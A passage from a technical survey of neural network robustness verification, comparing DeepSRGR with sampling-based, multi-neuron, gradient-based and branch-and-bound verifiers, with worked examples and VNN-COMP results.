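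Just below that threshold, the bound can be tiny. Trimming 1% from the range of each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels leaves 0.99^784 of the volume, or about 0.04%. So on images, a small change in radius would probably take the method from a very strong result to none. Yang and colleagues ran no quantitative test on MNIST that could show this.

Volume is also a weak measure of safety in high dimensions. In the same example with 784 inputs, the wrong class wins if their average is at least 0.5. The box bound on the misclassified share is 100%, but the true share is below 10⁻⁴² by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of independent random numbers strays far from its expected value. The network is therefore η-robust for practically any η below 1, yet an attacker can find an adversarial example just by raising every pixel.

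### Guarantees from sampling

Sampling avoids the difficulty of computing volumes. If 688 random inputs from the ball all keep their class, the misclassified share is below 1% with 99.9% confidence, because a share of 1% or more would produce such a sample less than once in a thousand tries. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the input. But an unlucky sample can give a false bound, whereas DeepSRGR's bound is always true if the arithmetic is exact.

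Mangal, Nori and Orso use abstract interpretation to find regions that could violate robustness, then draw more samples there to estimate the probability of a violation. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes PROVERO, which relies on sampling and runs on large networks within an hour. PROVERO tests the adversarial density, the fraction of inputs around a given input that are adversarial examples.

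Lijun Zhang's group later moved in this direction too. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepPAC, a three-step method that treats the network as a black box. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

1. Draw random inputs from the ball and record how far each wrong class's score lies above or below that of the original class.
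2. Use a linear program to fit an affine function to these differences, with the smallest margin λ that covers every sample.
3. Find the largest value of the affine function on the ball, which lies at a corner given by the signs of the coefficients. If this value plus λ is negative for every wrong class, the network passes.

A theorem from robust control gives the number of samples needed. In an example with two inputs, Li, Sun and colleagues need 2,182 samples to ensure, with 99.9% confidence, that the fitted function is within λ of the network on at least 99% of the input square. The fitted function is −22.405 + 2.8x₁ − 9.095x₂, with λ = 9.821. Its largest value on the square, after adding λ, is −0.69, so this network passes.

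Passing implies that at most 1% of the ball is misclassified, with the same confidence. It doesn't imply local robustness, because that 1% can contain adversarial examples. In practice the test is much stricter than plain sampling because it extrapolates to corners that random inputs almost never reach. In the 784-input example, random sampling would find no misclassified inputs, while DeepPAC would learn the affine rule exactly and use it to identify the misclassified corner.

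Their comparison on 12 MNIST networks shows the same difference. PROVERO mostly accepted radii above 100 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255. PGD, a standard attack, had already found adversarial examples at smaller radii. DeepPAC's radii mostly lay between the largest radius that ERAN could prove and the smallest at which PGD succeeded.

DeepPAC also scales to far larger networks than DeepSRGR, whose quantitative test used networks with 300 neurons. Li, Sun and colleagues applied DeepPAC to two ResNet50 image classifiers with almost 37 million hidden neurons, at a radius of 4 out of 255. On images from ten ImageNet classes, it accepted 30 of 50 cases for one network and 29 of 50 for the other, in about half an hour each on a desktop computer. With all 1,000 classes, they fitted a single function for the lead over the best rival class, and the numbers accepted fell to 10 and 6.

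### Later sound methods

In the preprint, Yang and colleagues make a doubtful claim to be the first to verify quantitative robustness with a strict soundness guarantee. They count PROVEN, a 2019 method, among the sampling-based ones, but Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, describe it as analytical and sound. PROVEN computes linear bounds on the network's output, much as DeepPoly does, and then the probability that these bounds have the right sign. It uses the slanted inequality directly, without a box around it, so in the five-input example it could give the true 2.5%.

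Recent sound methods bound the probability from above and below, so they can also prove that a network is not η-robust, whereas DeepSRGR gives only an upper limit on the misclassified share. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) split the input region repeatedly, set aside the parts they can prove entirely good or entirely bad, and add up the probabilities of each kind. On an ACAS Xu robustness study, their tool took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier sound tool. They also note that the problem is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

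Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the splits by sampling near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and fitting a regression tree, whose leaves become the new boxes. For inputs with Gaussian noise on nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between their upper and lower bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points, in at most six and a half minutes. Halving the longest side didn't finish within two hours on any of them. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap was 8 to 65 points, and Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the curse of dimensionality remains in the worst case.

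Wang and Tsiotras split uncertain neurons instead of input ranges, so the number of pixels doesn't determine the number of cases. Each case fixes the signs of some neurons, and linear bounds limit the probability that an input produces those signs and a correct output. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, and they report that it outperforms earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR10 networks. The probabilities are easiest to compute for Gaussian inputs. For other distributions, they suggest integration or Monte Carlo sampling, and with sampling the result again depends on which samples are drawn.

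## How does the approach compare with later verifiers?

DeepSRGR stops making progress when narrower ranges no longer improve the linear bounds on the remaining uncertain neurons. Later verifiers handle those neurons differently, and the strongest split each one into its two cases. Only one published test compares DeepSRGR directly with a later tool, so much of the comparison has to rely on intermediate results.

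### Approximating several neurons together

Planet's triangle is the tightest convex approximation of one ReLU, but a set of neurons can satisfy all their triangles with values they could never produce together. The four-neuron network that defeated DeepSRGR is an example. Its second class has the score

ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(−b), where a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂.

With x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, this score never exceeds 2, but the separate upper lines allow values up to 4, which is above the first class's constant score of 3.

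Multi-neuron relaxation looks at a and b together. Because a + b = 2x₁ and a − b = 2x₂, the pair (a, b) always lies in a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). At these corners, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals 2, 2, 0 and 0, which are also the values of 1 + (a + b)/2. A convex function that equals a linear one at the corners of a polygon can't exceed it inside, so

ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2

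on the whole diamond. The two separate lines add up to 2 + (a + b)/2, which is looser by 1. The same argument for −a and −b gives 1 − (a + b)/2. Adding the two joint bounds limits the second class's score to 2, which proves that the first class leads by at least 1.

The choice of groups matters. Pairing a with −a gains nothing here, because ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) is 2 at both ends of the range of a, and any convex set containing both ends also allows 2 in the middle.

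Two tools from ETH Zurich, kPoly (2019) and its successor PRIMA (2022), apply this idea to real networks. PRIMA divides the input range of a small group of neurons according to their signs, as Zhong, Ta and Khoo explain in *ARENA*. Each ReLU is linear on each piece, and PRIMA encloses all the pieces in one convex set. It approximates that set because exact convex hulls take too much computation.

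A layer with 200 uncertain neurons has about 1.3 million possible groups of three, so a tool has to select which groups to use. *Boosting Multi Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents FaGMR, which estimates the volume of each group's convex hull without computing the hull, then computes only the hulls with small estimated volumes. On MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, it was faster than earlier tools and usually more precise.

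### ARENA, the direct successor

Zhong, Ta and Khoo, at the National University of Singapore, built ARENA on DeepSRGR's loop of linear programs and repeated DeepPoly runs. They add PRIMA's constraints for groups of three uncertain neurons to the linear programs. Their reason is that extra rounds gained DeepSRGR almost nothing, which they attribute to the triangle relaxation treating each neuron separately.

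ARENA can also handle several wrong classes at once. It encloses their regions in a single convex hull, which it can write as a list of linear inequalities. In one example, DeepPoly's lower bound on the first class's lead over each of its two rivals is −0.2. Refining on the hull raises both bounds to 0.2, which proves the property in one pass. Refining on class 2 alone raises that class's bound to 0.7. The hull gives a looser bound because it also contains points where neither rival wins, such as the scores (2, 1, 1).

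On a 6 × 200 MNIST network, handling five classes at a time cut the average time for images that needed refinement from 4,810 to 1,297 seconds, but reduced the number of proofs from 26 to 23. By default, ARENA starts with one class at a time and switches to groups after a class that takes at most two rounds.

ARENA makes two other changes that address weaknesses of DeepSRGR. It runs the network on the points that the linear programs return to check whether they are real counterexamples, a test that DeepSRGR lacks. It also tries the hardest class first, so a failed attempt takes less time than in DeepSRGR, which leaves that class until last.

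For the comparison, Zhong and colleagues rewrote DeepSRGR's refinement in C, because the original was a Python program that didn't support convolutional networks. On average over ten networks, ARENA settled 15.8% more images than DeepSRGR and 16.6% more than PRIMA. These figures appear to be percentage points, since ARENA settled 582 images in total, a third more than PRIMA's 438.

An image counts as settled if the tool proves robustness or finds an adversarial example, but DeepSRGR can't find adversarial examples. ARENA found them for 65 images. With at most 100 images per network, these account for at least 6.5 points of its 15.8-point gain over DeepSRGR. The gain in proofs is therefore at most about nine points, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the three-neuron constraints from that of the other changes.

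The table shows how many images each tool proved robust, out of at most 100 per network. α,β-CROWN is a verifier that splits neurons and runs on a GPU. Its figures are for the November 2022 version.

| Network | Radius | PRIMA | ARENA | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 × 100 | 0.028 | 69 | 63 | 81 |
| MNIST 5 × 100 | 0.08 | 53 | 77 | 87 |
| MNIST 6 × 100 | 0.025 | 38 | 45 | 82 |
| MNIST 9 × 100 | 0.023 | 34 | 44 | 77 |
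| MNIST 6 × 200 | 0.016 | 34 | 48 | 87 |
| MNIST 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 29 | 43 | 79 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.11 | 70 | 69 | 83 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 0.1 | 59 | 66 | 82 |
| CIFAR10 6 × 500 | 0.0032 | 20 | 31 | 21 |
| CIFAR10, medium convolutional | 0.006 | 30 | 31 | 36 |
| Total | | 436 | 517 | 715 |

PRIMA did better than ARENA on the 3 × 100 network because it encoded two of the three hidden layers exactly, as a mixed integer program. α,β-CROWN also used such an encoding on the 6 × 100, 6 × 200, 9 × 100 and 9 × 200 networks, where its lead over ARENA was largest.

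Zhong, Ta and Khoo (2023) claimed in the conference abstract of *ARENA* that their tool verified more images than α,β-CROWN. This was true of α,β-CROWN's August 2022 version, which proved 225 images on five MNIST networks, while ARENA proved 328. The November version proved 393 on the same networks. It was also faster than ARENA on all eleven networks in the later test, averaging 7 to 600 seconds per image against ARENA's 88 to 3,858. The two tools ran on different hardware, though, since ARENA runs on an ordinary processor.

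Other researchers have continued to work on refinement. In *Towards an Effective and Interpretable Refinement Approach for DNN Verification*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2023) argue that recent methods usually take many steps and that the reason for each step is hard to interpret. They propose SURGEON to address these problems.

### Replacing the linear programs with gradients

DeepSRGR uses the negated property to tighten the ranges of neurons deep inside the network. Program analysts have long done something similar with forward-backward abstract interpretation. The forward pass computes which values the inputs can lead to, and the backward pass computes which earlier values could have caused a violation of the property. The analysis intersects the two results to get tighter ranges, and it can repeat the passes. DeepSRGR's linear programs combine the two directions because they contain the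 constraints of every layer, including the assumption that the network picks the wrong class.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) describes INVPROP, which also works backwards from the outputs. It computes a set guaranteed to contain every input that leads to a given set of outputs. If the output set is "class t wins" and the computed set contains no input in the ball, the network never predicts t in the ball. INVPROP attaches a multiplier to the output constraint and adjusts the multiplier by gradient steps, so it doesn't need a linear-programming solver.

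The two-input network from the refinement paper shows how a multiplier works. DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin is 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5, with both inputs between −1 and 1. At any counterexample this expression is at most 0, so subtracting it γ times from x₂, for some γ ≥ 0, can only increase the result:

x₂ ≤ x₂ − γ(0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5).

The largest value of the right-hand side on the square is |1 − 1.5γ| − γ. At γ = 0 this is 1, the original upper bound on x₂. At γ = 0.5 it is −0.25, and at γ = 2/3 it reaches its minimum of −2/3, the same bound DeepSRGR gets from its linear program.

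Every value of γ gives a valid bound in exact arithmetic, so the search can stop at any time.

The main advantage of gradient methods is speed on a GPU. They have to improve as many bounds as DeepSRGR does with its thousands of linear programs, but each step consists of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for thousands of neurons at once. However, a gradient search may stop short of the best bound that a solver would find.

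INVPROP's published tests include networks with up to 167,000 neurons and inputs with 8,112 dimensions. In a control problem called the double integrator, the task was to enclose all states that lead to an obstacle. INVPROP's enclosure had an approximation ratio of 1.46 (lower is better) and took 18 seconds. ReBreach-LP, an earlier method, had a ratio of 4,021 and took 43 seconds, even though it also divided the input region into parts. Nobody has run DeepSRGR on this problem, so these results don't show how it would compare.

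Gradients can also be used to choose the lower lines around uncertain neurons, which DeepPoly picks by area alone. For example, if the margin is ReLU(x) − x/2 with x between −1 and 1.5, its true minimum is 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with the lower line λx gives the bound (λ − 0.5)x, whose minimum is −0.75 for λ = 0, −0.5 for λ = 1 and exactly 0 for λ = 0.5. α-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, finds such slopes by gradient ascent.

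α,β-CROWN optimises the bounds of the intermediate layers and the output together, according to its team's description in the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. DeepSRGR instead alternates between linear programs and DeepPoly runs.

### Splitting uncertain neurons

α,β-CROWN takes the step that DeepSRGR lacks and splits uncertain neurons into their two cases, using branch and bound. It first computes bounds for the whole region with linear lines like DeepPoly's. If the margin could still be negative, it picks an uncertain neuron and computes new bounds for each case. It discards a case if the margin is now positive and splits it again if not.

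In the refinement paper's two-input example, only one neuron is uncertain, and its input is x₁ − x₂. Splitting it gives the margins 2x₂ + 2.5 and x₁ + x₂ + 2.5. Both are at least 0.5 over the whole input square, so one split completes the proof. In the harder version, which took DeepSRGR three rounds, the same split gives a minimum margin of 0.1 in both cases.

To verify the four-neuron network, a verifier also needs a way to use the condition that defines each subproblem. Suppose it has split the first neuron and is working on the case a ≥ 0. The second neuron's input is −a, so that neuron is definitely deactivated. Analyzing the square alone does not show this, because a ≥ 0 is not a limit on a single network input. β-CROWN adds a multiplier for the condition. Since a ≥ 0, the second neuron's input −a is at most −a + βa for any β ≥ 0, and β = 1 gives an upper bound of 0.

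Splitting on b in the same way completes the proof. Without the multipliers, the bound on the second class's score when a and b are both at least 0 would be 2 + x₁, which reaches 3 and allows a tie.

The method is complete because there are finitely many neurons to split, but each split can double the number of subproblems, so in practice whether it reaches an answer depends on the time limit.

Some verifiers also combine these approaches. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the approximation, and uses mixed integer programming on smaller networks. MN-BaB, another verifier that splits neurons, uses multipliers for constraints over several neurons, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *DeepCDCL*.

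Some recent verifiers use the negated property inside branch and bound, much as DeepSRGR uses it on the whole ball. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the α,β-CROWN team describes Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that can't contain a counterexample and tightens the intermediate bounds. The team reports that this method cut the size and running time of one group of control problems by more than half. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs in a smaller region while also splitting inputs and neurons.

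### The group's own complete search

Lijun Zhang's group also turned to splitting. Liu and colleagues, including Zhang, Pengfei Yang and Xiaowei Huang from the earlier papers, built DeepCDCL on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou already splits neurons, and DeepCDCL adds conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in satisfiability solvers that uses each dead end to avoid similar ones.

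Suppose the search has ruled out a path on which 30 neurons have fixed signs. The contradiction may come from only two of those choices, say that neurons p and q are both activated. The verifier then records the clause "p and q are not both activated". Whenever another path activates p, the verifier can deactivate q without computing any bounds. A short clause rules out more paths than a long one, so it helps to find the few choices that cause the contradiction.

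DeepCDCL uses elastic filtering, which Planet already used in 2017, to find the sign conditions on a path that cause a contradiction. It gives each condition a slack variable that allows a violation, then minimises the total slack with a linear program. The conditions that need the most slack are the most likely causes, so DeepCDCL enforces them one by one until the constraints contradict each other. The conditions enforced by then form the clause.

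The filtering requires solving many linear programs, so Liu and colleagues moved it to separate threads. These threads analyse the latest dead ends while the solvers keep working, and all the solvers share the resulting clauses. Liu and colleagues criticise Planet for using a general satisfiability solver to choose which neurons to split, without regard to the network's structure.

The institute's researchers compared DeepCDCL with Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks and on seven MNIST networks ranging in size from 10 × 10 to 6 × 256. On ACAS Xu, DeepCDCL apparently solved 47 more cases in which the property holds and two more in which it fails. On MNIST, the researchers removed 97 of the 567 tasks because a standard attack had already succeeded on them. On the remaining tasks, DeepCDCL proved four more properties than Marabou but found six fewer counterexamples.

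DeepCDCL's search method explains the difference. A proof has to rule out every path, and learned clauses rule out many at once. For one MNIST image, Marabou explored 179 states and DeepCDCL only 17. A search for a counterexample can benefit from exploring many regions in parallel, but when a DeepCDCL solver enters a region without one, it stays there until it has proved that none exists.

The paper does not compare its approach with α,β-CROWN or DeepSRGR. A group at George Mason University independently developed the same idea in NeuralSAT. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) introduces NeuralSAT as a prototype with clause learning and a solver made for neural networks. Unlike DeepCDCL, NeuralSAT has taken part in the international competition.

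### The competition results

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. The organisers run each tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of one network and one property, and has a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others are scored in proportion to their points.

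No tool from the Institute of Software took part in 2025 or 2026. The table lists the scores of the leading tools in the main track. Ladner and colleagues also report how many properties each tool proved, not counting counterexamples.

| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | Properties proved, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 | 1,947 |
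| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 878 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | 665.3 | 544 |

In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in this track, or 94%. Developers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, optimised slopes and a GPU solver that splits neurons. PyRAT, from the French research centre CEA List, follows AI² in using abstract interpretation on zonotopes, and adds splitting. The organisers concluded in both years that the best tools combine linear bounds on a GPU with branch and bound.

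SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much can be proved without splitting. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote it as a baseline that runs an attack, computes CROWN bounds, and then optimises the slopes with α-CROWN. It proved 544 properties, about 27% of α,β-CROWN's total. The gap overstates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and α,β-CROWN has other refinements.

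The networks in the main track range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million in VGGNet16, an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs. The largest network in the DeepSRGR experiments, 6 × 500, has about 1.6 million parameters. However, size is a poor measure of difficulty, because a large network is easy to verify on a small enough region.

Time is a clearer obstacle. Time limits in the 2026 main track average about 141 seconds per instance, while DeepSRGR took 781 seconds on average even on the 3 × 100 network. The benchmark with networks closest in shape to DeepSRGR's has seven layers of 250 neurons and allows 30 seconds. DeepSRGR's prototype would mostly time out, although a GPU version might do better.

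Complete search can still leave properties unsettled. Kaulen also tested α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six convolutional networks that their developers had trained to be easy to verify. It failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each, and on the hardest network it timed out on 14% of the properties.

The competition also deals with conflicting answers, like the one between the group's two Reluplex runs in 2019. A tool that claims a violation must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another because of rounding. Under the 2026 rules, an input whose outputs miss a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it doesn't count as evidence against a tool that claims a proof.

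In 2026, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. Several benchmarks are designed to expose such errors. One encodes logic formulas with known answers as networks, so any false proof will be detected.

No common benchmark allows a direct comparison of DeepSymbol or DeepSRGR with the current leaders. The closest comparison for DeepSRGR is through ARENA, which settled more images than the rewritten DeepSRGR but proved fewer than α,β-CROWN on all but one network. DeepSymbol has no such indirect comparison, because the group tested it mostly on brightened digits and later researchers haven't repeated the test. DeepCDCL and the competition both use the 45 ACAS Xu networks, but Liu and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per task on a large server, while the competition allows an average of about two minutes.
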